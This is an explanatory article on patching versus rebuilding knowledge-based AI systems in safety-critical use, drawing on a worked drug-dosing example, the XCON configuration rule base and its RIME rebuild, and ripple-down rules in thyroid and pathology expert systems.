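# Patching or rebuilding knowledge-based AI systems in safety-critical use

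## What it means to patch or rebuild an AI system

A knowledge-based AI system makes decisions using stored knowledge, which people have written down as rules or a training process has extracted from data. This knowledge is never complete, so the system will eventually handle some input wrongly. The people in charge can then patch the system, correcting the failure they have seen without changing the design, or rebuild it, replacing the representation, architecture or decision method that produced the failure. Software engineers have long faced this choice, but the consequences are more serious when the system advises doctors, steers cars or keeps aircraft apart.

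An invented case shows the options. A hospital runs a program that advises doctors on the daily dose of a drug, normally 100 mg. In a healthy patient, the kidneys remove half of the drug and the liver removes the other half. The program multiplies the dose by 0.6 if the patient's kidneys are failing, and also by 0.6 if the patient takes a second drug that stops the liver from removing the first. Each correction is right on its own, but for the few patients who need both, the program multiplies twice and recommends 36 mg.

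That dose is far too high. The average level of a drug in the blood depends on the dose divided by the clearance (the volume of blood cleared of the drug each hour), and the clearances of the two routes add up. If each route clears 5 litres an hour in a healthy patient, the total is 10. Failing kidneys reduce it to 1 + 5 = 6, and the blocking drug reduces it to 5 + 1 = 6, which is where the 0.6 comes from. With both conditions the total is 1 + 1 = 2, so the right dose is 20 mg. At 36 mg the patient's average blood level is 80 percent above the target.

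The hospital could add an exception that sets the dose at 20 mg for this combination. A programmer could write it in an afternoon, but it wouldn't correct the dose for other pairs of conditions whose effects the program multiplies when it should add them. If the program had learned its doses from past prescriptions, the hospital could retrain it with more patients of this kind. The hospital could also stop using the program for these patients and have a pharmacist set the dose. Or it could replace the multipliers with data on how each condition affects each route of clearance, and calculate the dose from the sum. That version would produce the 20 mg dose without anyone entering the number. It would also handle new combinations, provided that the clearance figures are right and the drug leaves the body by those two routes.

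Real dosing research works similarly. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and dose optimization of GST-HG171 in renal impairment* describes a model of how the body handles the drug GST-HG171 when patients take it with ritonavir, which slows the breakdown of many other drugs. The researchers developed the model with clinical data from healthy people and people with kidney impairment. Its predictions were off by an average factor of 1.12 for total exposure and 1.20 for peak level. They used it to derive doses of 100 or 150 mg for mild impairment and 50 or 100 mg for moderate impairment, each with 100 mg of ritonavir.

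### Rules, inference and learned models

A knowledge base is the stored information a system works from. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) describes its smallest pieces as terms, such as "meningitis" and "surgery" in MYCIN, an early expert system for bacterial infections. A rule joins terms into a sentence of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Inference uses the stored knowledge and the details of one patient to produce an output.

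The European Union's AI Act covers only systems that infer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) recognise two families of inference technique. Machine learning derives its models from data, while "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches reason from rules, facts and relationships encoded by human experts, as early expert systems for medical diagnosis did. The Commission therefore reserves "knowledge-based" for hand-encoded systems. A broader sense of the term, which includes both families, is more useful for comparing repairs, since a rule base and a neural network can both be wrong about the same patient.

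A learned model is a function that training has fitted to examples. Nobody writes its rules, which changes what a repair can guarantee. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the component's specification. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Learning methods also tend to achieve a low overall error rate by making more errors on rare cases. The failure in the dosing example is therefore the kind to expect from a learned adviser. Retraining on data from more such patients amends the specification, but the hospital has to test the retrained model to find out which combinations it now gets right, because it cannot read this from the model.

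### What makes a use safety-critical

A system is safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. The National Academies define risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Perfect safety is not possible. A rare overdose can pose more risk than a common nuisance, and an average can hide it. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, describes a hypothetical driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect people in wheelchairs.

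The same code can be dangerous in one system and tolerable in another. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) found that an older machine, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors, but its hardware interlocks limited the error's effects. They concluded that safety depends on the whole system in which software runs.

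### From one failure to a class of failures

Hospitals have had real problems similar to the dosing problem. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions in tools that use medication records, most of them alerts to doctors. All nine involved a failure to handle the route by which a patient takes a drug. Several hospitals had an alert that suggested beta-blockers for heart patients unless the patient already took one. The list of beta-blockers included timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, so the alert didn't fire for heart patients whose only beta-blocker was the eye drops. Elsewhere, an alert for monitoring cyclosporine blood levels, which transplant patients need, also fired for people using cyclosporine eye drops, and one annoyed doctor typed "cyclosporine is eye drops!" into the override box.

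Staff patched several of these alerts by correcting them one at a time. Wright and colleagues also recommend searching every drug list for entries that include both a form that reaches the bloodstream and a form that mostly does not. This is a class-level fix, meant to correct a whole group of related failures, including those not yet discovered. A deeper change would be to rebuild how the drug vocabulary itself represents medicines. RxNorm, a standard American vocabulary, attaches drug classes and medical uses to the ingredient without specifying the route, so any list built at that level includes both eye drops and tablets.

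One of the nine cases shows the risk of a broad fix. A hospital had set its record system to ignore duplicate prescriptions when the routes differed, which is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and the same drug in tablet form. The setting was right for most such duplicates, but it also silenced the alert where it mattered most, for patients on both an oral and an injected blood thinner, a dangerous combination. Wright and colleagues argue from cases and did not measure how many failures an audit or a new representation would prevent.

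### Regressions and revalidation

A change can also cause a regression, which is a new failure on inputs that the system once handled correctly. Regressions have been a large share of software problems in medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, according to the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), someone introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release. These figures don't include the number of changes that caused no trouble, or distinguish small patches from large redesigns.

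The FDA calls for revalidation after any change, even a small one. The developer should analyse the change's effect on the whole system, then test the parts it did not touch but might have affected. For the dosing program, that means rerunning it on ordinary patients as well as the rare ones.

How often do corrections backfire in systems that learn? He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, measured this by separating three questions that people easily run together: whether a change repairs the failure that prompted it, whether it repairs related failures, and whether it leaves the system better overall. The overall figure is simple:

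net change = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) ÷ number of test cases

He first analysed public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which software revises a coding program after the program fails a task. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. Across 145 edits, the failure that prompted the edit was no more likely to disappear than the program's other failures.

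In a controlled experiment, He then had a small language model rewrite its own short instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong. When the original instructions were sound, the rewrites fixed the question shown 52 percent of the time and other failures 27 percent of the time, but the overall score fell by 19 points on average. About half of that loss disappeared under more lenient scoring, because the rewrites had often dropped a line that controlled the length and layout of answers. The rewrites helped when many failures shared one cause that an edit could fix. When He planted faulty rules in the instructions beforehand, such as one that rounded every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, the rewrites raised the score by 5.4 points.

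He's quiz-answering model, programs that play Go, and rule bases that configure computer orders are not safety-critical, since nobody is hurt when they make mistakes. But they show the mechanism clearly, because a researcher can run the same 180 quiz questions before and after a change and count every repair and every break. A hospital can't do this with its patients. Quiz results don't show how much breakage is tolerable in safety-critical use.

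### Restricting the system

No longer using the dosing program for patients with both conditions shrinks its operating domain, the conditions in which it may work, without changing its knowledge. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system that may run only on freeways, by day and in good weather. A restriction is fast, and it can remove a danger before anyone fully understands the failure. But something has to detect when a case lies outside the domain. A car that relies on learned vision to detect fog will sometimes miss it and drive where it should not. In the hospital, detection depends on the medication list, and if nobody has recorded the blocking drug, the program will treat the patient as an ordinary kidney case.

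A restricted system also needs a fallback that takes over, which can be a safer behaviour, a simpler controller or a human helper such as a pharmacist. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a driverless train that loses its laser distance sensor carries on with cameras alone, more slowly and with wider gaps. The same chapter warns that people who see too many prompts begin to click them away without reading them, which makes a human fallback less reliable.

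### A scale, and where one stands on it

Patch and rebuild are the ends of a scale. The 20 mg exception is at the patch end. A rule that sends every patient with two or more dose corrections to a pharmacist is closer to a rebuild, because it covers combinations that have not yet caused trouble. Calculating doses from clearance is at the rebuild end. Retraining is hard to place. It is a patch in terms of design, because the architecture and training method stay the same, but it can change every number in the model and therefore the advice for patients unconnected to the original failure. Menzies cites experiments in machine learning in which further experience led to a large-scale reorganisation of what the system had learned.

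Where a change falls on the scale also depends on which system one means. Replacing the dose calculator's multipliers with clearances is a rebuild to the programmer who maintains it, since nothing of the old method survives. The hospital's software department sees the same change as a patch, because it replaces one module in a prescribing system that keeps its patient records, alerts and screens. Both descriptions are correct, and people can argue about whether to "rebuild the system" without noticing that they mean different systems. It is more useful to ask which part changes and which failures that part was producing.

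### The case for each

People who favour patching point out that it is quick, which matters a lot while patients are still receiving the wrong dose. A patch keeps what already works, including behaviour whose reasons nobody wrote down. It also leaves a known baseline, so when the old and new versions are run on the same stored cases, any difference comes from the change. A rebuilt system will still need repairs. The National Academies hold that a system in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing, must have a continuing loop of collecting new cases and retraining. Rebuilding also costs money and requires fresh approval.

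The argument for rebuilding starts from the idea that separate faults can share a cause. Engineers fixed the Therac-25's software flaws as they found them, but Leveson and Turner judged that this did not solve the machine's safety problems. They thought that rewriting software to get a clean and simple design "may be safer in many cases". Patches also accumulate. Each exception is one more thing the next programmer has to understand before changing anything, and it is hard to call a system safe if nobody understands it. If the remaining danger lies in many rare failures, correcting the ones that have already happened may barely reduce it.

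Neither side can assume that a failure has been diagnosed correctly. One of the rules that He planted made the model write numbers as words, so that it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In 12 cases the model was given a failure that this rule had caused. None of the 12 rewrites removed the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly. In six cases the model's diagnosis was that it had not followed the rule, when it had. The model was small and had been instructed to keep the rules on answer format, but lifting that restriction helped in only 1 of 11 further attempts. The shared cause survived repeated patching, as advocates of rebuilding would predict, but deleting one line would have removed it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts diagnosis before redesign. It does not treat a kind of failure as persistent merely because it has happened more than once,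 and even for a persistent failure it recommends repairing the earliest cause that the evidence supports.

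## XCON: a rule base that became hard to change

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose parts from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Technical editors checked by hand that each order was complete and its parts would work together. This caused a bottleneck, and three attempts to automate the work failed, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986). John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University began the fourth attempt, which succeeded, in December 1978. Their program, R1, which Digital later renamed XCON, used if-then rules to add missing parts to an order and plan the layout of the 90 or so components in a typical VAX-11 computer.

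Digital put XCON into regular use in January 1980. By 1986 it was configuring over 97 percent of orders for VAX-11 systems. According to *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, Digital claimed that XCON cut the cost of mistakes by about $40 million a year. XCON was not safety-critical, but it is a useful case because Digital set out to rebuild a program that was working well.

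### How a new rule changes old ones

XCON's programmers wrote its rules in a language called OPS, which McDermott describes in *The Formative Years* (1981). An OPS program has a set of rules, a working memory that holds facts about the current order, and an interpreter. In each cycle, the interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match the facts in working memory, picks one and carries out its actions, which change the facts. The rules interact through working memory, which any rule can read and alter, rather than by calling each other.

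When several rules match at once, the interpreter has to choose which to run first. XCON relied heavily on a "special case" strategy, in which a rule that matches all the facts another rule matches, plus at least one more, is more specific and runs first.

Two real XCON rules, which Stefik (1995) translates into English, show how this works. Both apply when the program is assigning a power supply and the cabinet has room for one. In simplified form:

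- **Add:** if no regulator is available, add one to the order.
- **Place:** if a regulator is available, put the power supply and the regulator in the free space.

Neither rule mentions the other, but Add creates the fact that Place is waiting for, so Place can fire in a later cycle. Now suppose that a programmer writes a third rule for the same situation (this one is invented):

- **Battery:** if a regulator is available and a backup battery still needs a place, put the battery in the free space.

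Battery matches everything that Place matches, plus the waiting battery, so it runs first and fills the space. Place then no longer matches, so the power supply stays out of the cabinet. The programmer has not changed Place, and tests on orders without batteries would not reveal the fault. If the programmer then adds conditions to Place to fix this, Place may start to run before another rule that used to run first.

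Digital's programmers controlled the order of work partly by writing conditions about timing into the rules. The University of Auckland's notes include the full text of one XCON rule, which puts a certain kind of disk drive into a cabinet. About six of its 14 conditions concern timing, not whether the disk fits. One makes the rule wait until every disk on a different connection, the IDC bus, has a place. If Digital had begun selling a new disk for that bus before anyone wrote a rule to place it, this rule would have stopped firing on orders that contained both the old disk and the new one.

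McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, and each rule had a condition naming its subtask. Stefik describes several hundred subtasks in six stages, from checking the order for gross errors to adding the cables. The designers arranged the stages so that later decisions would mostly depend on earlier ones and the program would rarely have to undo its work. But an early choice could still cause trouble much later, so the programmers added subtasks that looked ahead for conflicts. Stefik attributes much of the difficulty of maintaining XCON to these look-ahead subtasks, which prevented bad configurations but made distant parts of the program depend on each other.

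### Growth and a first rebuild

McDermott's prototype had about 250 rules in April 1979 and could configure simple orders. He then gave it harder orders, showed the results to Digital's experts, and wrote new rules to correct the mistakes they found. By the end of September, the prototype had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

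Digital tested this version on 50 recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at Digital expected the program to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly soon. Between May and December 1980, however, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups. Two of these were wrong rules and missing rules, so the rule base was at fault in roughly 16 percent of orders. Another was confusion by the person reporting the problem. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for.

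By then McDermott and three colleagues had already rebuilt the program once. In early 1980 a new version of the language, OPS5, became available. Translating the old rules directly would have taken a few weeks, but they spent about four person-months reimplementing the program, and the number of rules fell from 750 to 500. They dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been reached, because these had proved unnecessary, and another 50 because OPS5 made it easier to look up facts about a component. They removed about 150 more by merging duplicates, replacing groups of special rules with general ones, and simplifying the program's methods. They also added about 50, half for new abilities and half to replace procedures that the old program had kept outside its rules.

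McDermott concluded that a program like this has to grow piece by piece, because experts recall much of what they know only when they see a mistake. That growth tends to make the knowledge base "convoluted" and hard for people to follow. Once most of the knowledge is in, a rewrite can make it much clearer, and he expected XCON to need more than one. On this view, the patches collect the knowledge that the rebuild then organises. A rebuild in April 1979 would have had only a third of the rules to work from.

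His article also contains good evidence for patching. Later in 1980, Digital asked for two abilities that nobody had planned for. XCON had to configure incomplete orders without adding the missing parts, and to follow special instructions for customers who were buying many nearly identical systems. The programmers added about 150 rules and changed almost none of the old ones. They also gave XCON the ability to plan floor layouts and added about 100 rules to fill gaps that the problem reports had exposed. By December, less than a year after the rebuild had made it smaller, XCON was back up to 850 rules.

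Digital's own staff took over the maintenance around this time. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, the handover took about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The rule base had reached about 3,500 rules by 1986. Of the 2,500 additions that Bobrow and colleagues break down, a little under 40 percent made major refinements to the program's knowledge, 10 percent made minor ones, about 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent extended the task itself, for example to floor layout. So about half of these additions came from Digital expanding what the program had to do. A cleaner design might have made that work easier, but Digital would still have had to do it.

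*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. These figures made XCON a standard example of the maintenance problem. Its performance was satisfactory, but it was becoming increasingly hard to change.

### What RIME changed

Digital responded with RIME and began to use it to write a successor to XCON, called XCON-in-RIME. Soloway and colleagues describe RIME as a new rule-based language, while Bachant (1988) calls it a programming methodology. Programmers still wrote if-then rules, but RIME included guidance on how to organise them. Stefik explains its two main ideas.

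"Deliberate decision making" gave a name and a single place in the program to each recurring kind of decision, such as selecting a device, a container for a component, or a location inside that container. In XCON, the knowledge for such a decision was scattered among many rules, sometimes in several copies. To change how the program chose locations, a programmer had to find every relevant rule, and a missed copy could cause a fault in a rare order months later. With a single named process, the programmer had only one thing to edit. The names also made it easier to work out what a rule was for. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and, citing earlier work, point to rules whose functions and roles nobody had properly specified.

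"Propose-and-apply" set the order of steps in each decision. The program proposed the possible actions, eliminated the less desirable ones, selected one of those left, and carried it out. This separated three kinds of knowledge that a single XCON rule could mix: what is possible, what is preferable, and what to do once the choice is made.

In the invented battery example, under RIME, one rule would propose the power supply for the free space and another would propose the battery. A third would eliminate the battery, because the computer cannot run without a power supply. The program would compare the two before putting either in the cabinet. In the original design, the program chose the battery because the battery's rule happened to match one more fact. Under RIME, the preference is a separate rule that a maintainer can read and correct, and a programmer who adds another component for that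 space knows where to look for the components competing with it.

The same structure helped with choices that the program could not sensibly make one at a time. XCON's third stage had to put devices in a good electrical order, which made the computer faster, while fitting them into as few cabinets as possible. It already generated and compared combinations before committing to one. RIME turned that practice into a general pattern, so the rebuild kept a method that had worked in the old program.

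RIME could not make the task itself simple. Two components that need the same space will conflict however the rules are organized, and Stefik points out that even slight differences between orders can have broad consequences because components interact. RIME's structure made more of these interactions visible. Other designers tried other remedies. Yen and colleagues built a system in which programmers state, for each operation, how the program should choose among competing methods. Ripple-down rules limit interaction by attaching each exception to the rule it corrects.

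### Whether the rebuild worked

The 1987 paper evaluated XCON-in-RIME's potential to be easier to maintain. Digital was still writing the program, so nobody could yet compare several years of real changes to the old and new versions. Evaluators could compare how the two designs organised their knowledge and reason about what a change would involve, but they could not yet know whether programmers would keep to the structure under deadline pressure, or whether the new version would become tangled in its own way after seven years. Bachant, one of the paper's three authors, had helped to develop RIME. None of this makes the judgement wrong, but it was a forecast by people close to the project.

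The later figures do not show whether RIME succeeded. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) is an account by members of Digital's own team. The University of Auckland's notes, which draw on it, say XCON had 10,129 rules by September 1988. Stefik cites the same article for a total of about 17,500 rules, about 40 percent of which changed each year, but he includes the rules of XSEL, a companion program that helped salespeople put orders together. The fall from 50 to 40 percent may therefore reflect a difference in which rules were counted, and 40 percent of 17,500 is 7,000 changed rules a year, more than double the earlier number. Turnover also depends mostly on how often the products and the task change. A better design might even raise it, since people make more changes when changes are easy.

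The useful measure would be how long a typical change takes, including finding and repairing whatever it breaks. Stefik explains how RIME was meant to reduce this time but gives no figures for how much it did. The case for RIME therefore rests on a convincing diagnosis of the problem and a design that fits it. McDermott's 1980 rebuild cut the number of rules by a third, but that figure doesn't measure how long the next change took.

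### The cost of the next change

XCON's performance was acceptable, so Digital's reason for rebuilding had to lie in the changes still to come. A simple formula gives the size of the benefit:

hours saved per year = changes per year × (hours per change before − hours per change after)

If a new design saved one hour on each of the 3,100 rules that changed in a year, Digital would gain 3,100 hours, nearly the annual work of two full-time programmers. If the rebuild took ten person-years, or about 17,000 hours, Digital would recover that time in five and a half years, or in less than a year and a half if the design saved four hours per change. For a rule base of the same size with only 155 changes a year, recovering the time at one hour per change would take more than a century. The rebuild time and savings are invented, but they show how much the case for rebuilding depends on how often the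 rules change. A large, ugly rule base that hardly ever changes may not be worth rebuilding.

By 1987 each change to XCON was getting harder, while the number of rules kept growing. Bobrow and colleagues had judged in 1986 that the cost of maintaining it was "still high, but very worthwhile" given what it earned. That was a respectable case for leaving XCON alone, since a company that saves $40 million a year can pay for a lot of awkward programming, but an average cost doesn't show how fast the cost is rising. A program can also give good answers for years without anyone being able to explain how its parts fit together, and the people who have to change it are the first to notice. Bachant wrote that XCON performed well in daily use, but that the understanding of its task seemed incomplete once she considered building a tool to collect knowledge for it.

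Interactions between rules are a bigger problem in a safety-critical system. Because of rules like Battery, revalidation has to cover more than the edited rule. A hospital changing 12 rules a day could not revalidate each change separately. It would have to release changes in batches, leaving known faults in use until the next release. A design that limits which rules can affect each other would shorten that wait and save programmers' time.

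Digital also had a fallback that many safety-critical systems lack. In 1980 a technical editor examined XCON's diagrams before technicians assembled the machine, and a missing cable would usually be noticed in the factory. Digital could therefore let real orders reveal gaps in its rules, as happened through the problem reports of 1980. A hospital can't wait for overdoses to reveal such gaps, so it has to find the bad interactions before release.

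Saving programmer hours may be a weaker reason to rebuild when every release needs new safety evidence. Maintainers probably make far fewer changes than Digital did, and the rebuilt system needs that evidence too. The stronger reason to rebuild a medical rule base would be that its maintainers can no longer tell which patients a change will affect.

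## Ripple-down rules: a clinical expert system built to be patched

The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system used in a hospital laboratory, had this problem. The program interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney and added comments to the reports sent to general practitioners. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, write that it had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and its maintainers could add only about two rules a day.

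In a conventional rule base, a maintainer corrects a wrong conclusion by editing the rule behind it. For example, a hypothetical rule reports a failing thyroid when thyroid hormone is low and TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. An expert rejects the comment for a patient who is seriously ill with something else, because other illnesses can disturb thyroid tests, so the maintainer adds "and the patient is not otherwise ill". The maintainer adds more conditions for a patient who has just had thyroid surgery and for another whose TSH is barely over the limit. After a few years the rule has ten conditions, and nobody remembers which patient each one was for. Loosening any of them could bring back an old mistake, and the patients the rule now excludes need new rules that repeat most of its conditions.

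Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the trouble to a misunderstanding about what experts provide. They argued that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it, and that the justification varies with the context. A doctor explaining to a colleague why a patient's thyroid is probably fine might say "she's very ill". That is a good reason for that patient in that conversation, but a bad rule if a programmer stores it as a general truth about ill people.

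"Never" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from maintaining one program, but the remedy requires only that experts judge particular cases better than they state general rules. Compton and Jansen proposed storing each justification with its context, in a structure they called ripple-down rules.

### Adding an exception

In the original version, a correction takes five steps:

1. The program gives a conclusion for a patient. An expert disagrees and enters the right one.
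2. The program finds the rule that produced the wrong conclusion and retrieves its "cornerstone case", the patient for whom an expert wrote that rule.
3. The program lists the differences between the two patients, and the expert picks one or more that justify a different conclusion.
4. The program attaches these features and the new conclusion to the faulty rule as an exception. The exception can fire only for patients who would otherwise have received the faulty rule's conclusion. The old rule stays as it was.
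5. The program stores the new patient as the exception's cornerstone case and checks that the earlier cornerstone cases still get the same conclusions.

Gaines and Compton work through four real patients from the reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1, which numbers its diagnoses from 00 (no thyroid disorder) to 60. All four had low T3, a thyroid hormone, and low FTI, an index of a second thyroid hormone. Case 2 had a normal TSH, and the rule for her was "T3 low and FTI low, so diagnosis 32". Case 25 met the same conditions, but her TSH was high and her diagnosis was 11, so the rule gained an exception for high TSH.

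Case 41 also had a high TSH, so the program gave her diagnosis 11, but the right answer was 15. She differed from case 25 in several ways, including that she was ill and that her record had a flag for borderline TSH. The expert chose the illness. The record for case 79 had no TSH result, so the high-TSH exception didn't apply and she received diagnosis 32, which was also wrong. The expert compared her with case 2 and wrote a second exception beside the first. Leaving out rules that none of these patients met, the tree looks like this:

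```
always                                     -> 00
  except if T3 low and FTI low             -> 32   (case 2)
      except if TSH high                   -> 11   (case 25)
          except if patient ill            -> 15   (case 41)
      or else, if TSH missing, record
      says hypothyroid, and patient ill    -> 14   (case 79)
```

The program works down the tree and gives the conclusion of the last rule that holds. Each patient therefore ends at exactly one rule, which limits what a patch can do:

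patients whose conclusion can change = patients who now end at the faulty rule and also meet the new conditions

The exception for case 41 can change the diagnosis only for ill patients who would have received diagnosis 11 from that rule. A maintainer of XCON could not limit a new rule this way.

The same technique can adjust a definition in one place. Preston, Compton and colleagues, in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, give the example of a program that counts any TSH above 6 as high. If that is wrong for a patient with a TSH of 6.5 whose other results are also borderline, the expert can add an exception that treats results between 6 and 8 differently at that point in the tree. Every other rule that uses high TSH keeps the old definition.

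This is the basis for the claim that patching can be sustainable. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* requires that a change not degrade what the system already does well, and that changes not become harder to make as the system grows. If a maintainer had to check each new rule against every existing one, building a base of n rules would take n(n − 1)/2 checks, or about two million for 2,000 rules. If each new rule needs a comparison with one stored patient case, the total is about 2,000. Maintainers don't check every pair in practice, but the difference explains why work on a conventional rule base can slow to two rules a day.

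The system limits which patients a patch can affect more reliably than it prevents regressions. Suppose an earlier patient was ill, had a high TSH and correctly received diagnosis 11. Nobody would have stored her case, because the program got it right. The exception for case 41 would change her diagnosis to 15, and the check would still pass, because the stored patient, case 25, was not ill. Preston and colleagues acknowledge that checking stored cases is "not total validation". Brian Gaines suggested storing every case, which would catch this kind of regression if the laboratory had already processed a similar case.

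### Several conclusions for one patient

A laboratory report may need comments on the thyroid, cholesterol and blood sugar, but the original tree gives one conclusion per patient. With ten possible comments on the thyroid and ten on cholesterol, experts may have to write 100 combined conclusions instead of 20 separate comments.

*Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Kang, Preston and Compton, describes a version that removes this restriction. The program tests every rule at the top level, then the exceptions to each rule that holds, and so on. The last rule that holds on each path supplies a comment. To withdraw a comment without replacing it, the expert adds a stopping rule, which is an exception with an empty conclusion.

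A new top-level rule can fire for any patient, so it has to be checked against more than one stored case. There may be no single feature that separates the new patient from all the stored ones, so the program shows the expert one stored case at a time. The expert picks a feature that sets the new patient apart from that case, and the program drops every stored case that no longer fits the rule. They repeat this until the rule no longer adds the new comment to any stored case where it would be wrong. A mistake in such a rule could still add an unwanted comment to any report, but it would not remove existing comments.

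### Use, effort and accuracy

Compton's group had to rebuild GARVAN-ES1 before anyone could patch it this way. Gaines and Compton report that about 550 simpler rules replaced the original 650, and that the group went from adding two rules a day to ten an hour. Part of the gain may have come from doing the job a second time, in a field the group already knew well.

Gaines and Compton also compare the accuracy of several rule bases built from 8,000 thyroid cases and tested on another 1,514. The hand-written ripple-down rules, built by correcting one patient at a time, were wrong on 2.8 percent of the test cases. Induct, a machine-learning program that builds the same kind of tree from all the cases at once, was wrong on 2.31 percent. It needed only 195 rules, while the hand-written rule base was nearly three times as large. They propose that experts patch the rules while data is scarce and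 that a learning program later shrink the rule base without changing how the experts maintain it.

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, generated comments for chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, written by a doctor training in chemical pathology. It supplied comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day. A pathologist checked the comments, so a bad rule would mislead a patient's doctor only if the pathologist missed the mistake.

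Members of the group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. Compton summarises a log from one laboratory where, over 29 months, pathologists added over 16,000 rules and the software interpreted 6,000,000 cases, or about one new rule for every 375 cases. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, says that adding a rule takes an expert about a minute on average, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. At that rate the 16,000 rules would have taken about 270 hours, or a little over nine hours a month. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* also cites a base of 3,000 rules that grew over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, which is good evidence that patching did not get harder as the rule base grew.

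The evidence on accuracy in use is weaker. *Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (Compton, 2013) analyses logs from 12 laboratories, whose 185 rule bases processed about 7.5 million reports in 2011. The laboratories sent out 85.4 percent of these without a human check. Staff rejected 9.7 percent of the reports they did check, but many of these rejections did not correct errors. For example, trainees reworded comments to suit themselves, and staff deleted the software's notes to them. Compton therefore prefers to estimate errors from the number of new rules, which was only 0.3 percent of the number of reports checked.

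That figure leaves out any error that the reviewer missed or that the senior expert didn't think worth a rule. It also depends on how diligent a laboratory is. One laboratory, which interpreted bone density results, checked every report and wrote rules for 53 percent of its rejections, compared with 3.5 percent overall. By Compton's measure, its error rate was 1.3 percent, about four times the average, although the laboratory rejected far fewer reports than most. Compton thinks its staff were working to improve their letters in a complicated field.

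Compton describes a study that directly checked the decisions of Valab, an older program that decides which laboratory results can go out without review. Seven experts went through 591 blood reports, and Valab had released 29 percent of the ones they thought a person should check. Individual experts were willing to release anywhere from 75 to 95 percent of the reports, so their judgment is itself an imprecise standard.

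The logs count reports, rejections and rules but don't record what happened to patients, so they cannot show whether a wrong comment ever led to wrong treatment. Pacific Knowledge Systems cites benefits to patients, including better detection of an inherited cholesterol disorder, but these are weak evidence about any harm from bad comments. Most of the evidence comes from people who developed the method, and Compton owns a small share of the company.

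Kang and colleagues tested the method under more controlled conditions by replacing the expert with a program, which used rules that Induct had learned from a complete set of cases. The ripple-down system started empty. Whenever its answer differed from the simulated expert's, the simulated expert supplied the answer and picked the distinguishing features. The researchers used thyroid cases, chess endgames and tic-tac-toe positions, each in nine random orders, and kept the last quarter of the cases for testing.

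Unless the simulated expert picked features at random, the patched systems had error rates close to those of Induct trained on the same cases, though Induct was slightly better once it had seen many cases. On the thyroid data, the expert needed to look at an average of only two to seven stored cases to make a rule precise enough. The patched systems got some earlier cases wrong again, but at a much lower rate than new cases.

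Kang and colleagues' experiment shows that local patches need not make a system unmanageable if someone reliable notices every error, a condition that would be hard for a hospital to meet. This is narrower than their conclusion that it is "perfectly adequate merely to keep patching errors with local corrections". The simulated expert in the experiment looked at every case, and its answer was correct by definition. It had also learned from the whole data set, including the quarter kept for testing.

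### Repetition and order

The same knowledge may have to appear in several branches of the structure. If two rules wrongly give the same comment for a new patient, both need an exception. In the commercial software, the expert writes the exception once and the software copies it to the other rules that gave the same wrong comment. Richards adds that in practice experts usually reach a precise enough rule after two or three cases. Because each rule takes a minute, the repetition adds little work.

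The repetition could matter more for safety. If medical guidance changes, the experts have to correct every branch that contains the old advice, and any branch they miss will stay wrong until a patient's case reaches it and someone notices. Researchers tried to let many rules share one definition of a concept by using nested ripple-down rules, in which one tree's conclusion can serve as a condition in another. Richards reports that changing one concept could then change others, and that the extra structure seemed to make maintenance harder. Keeping patches local therefore means accepting some repetition.

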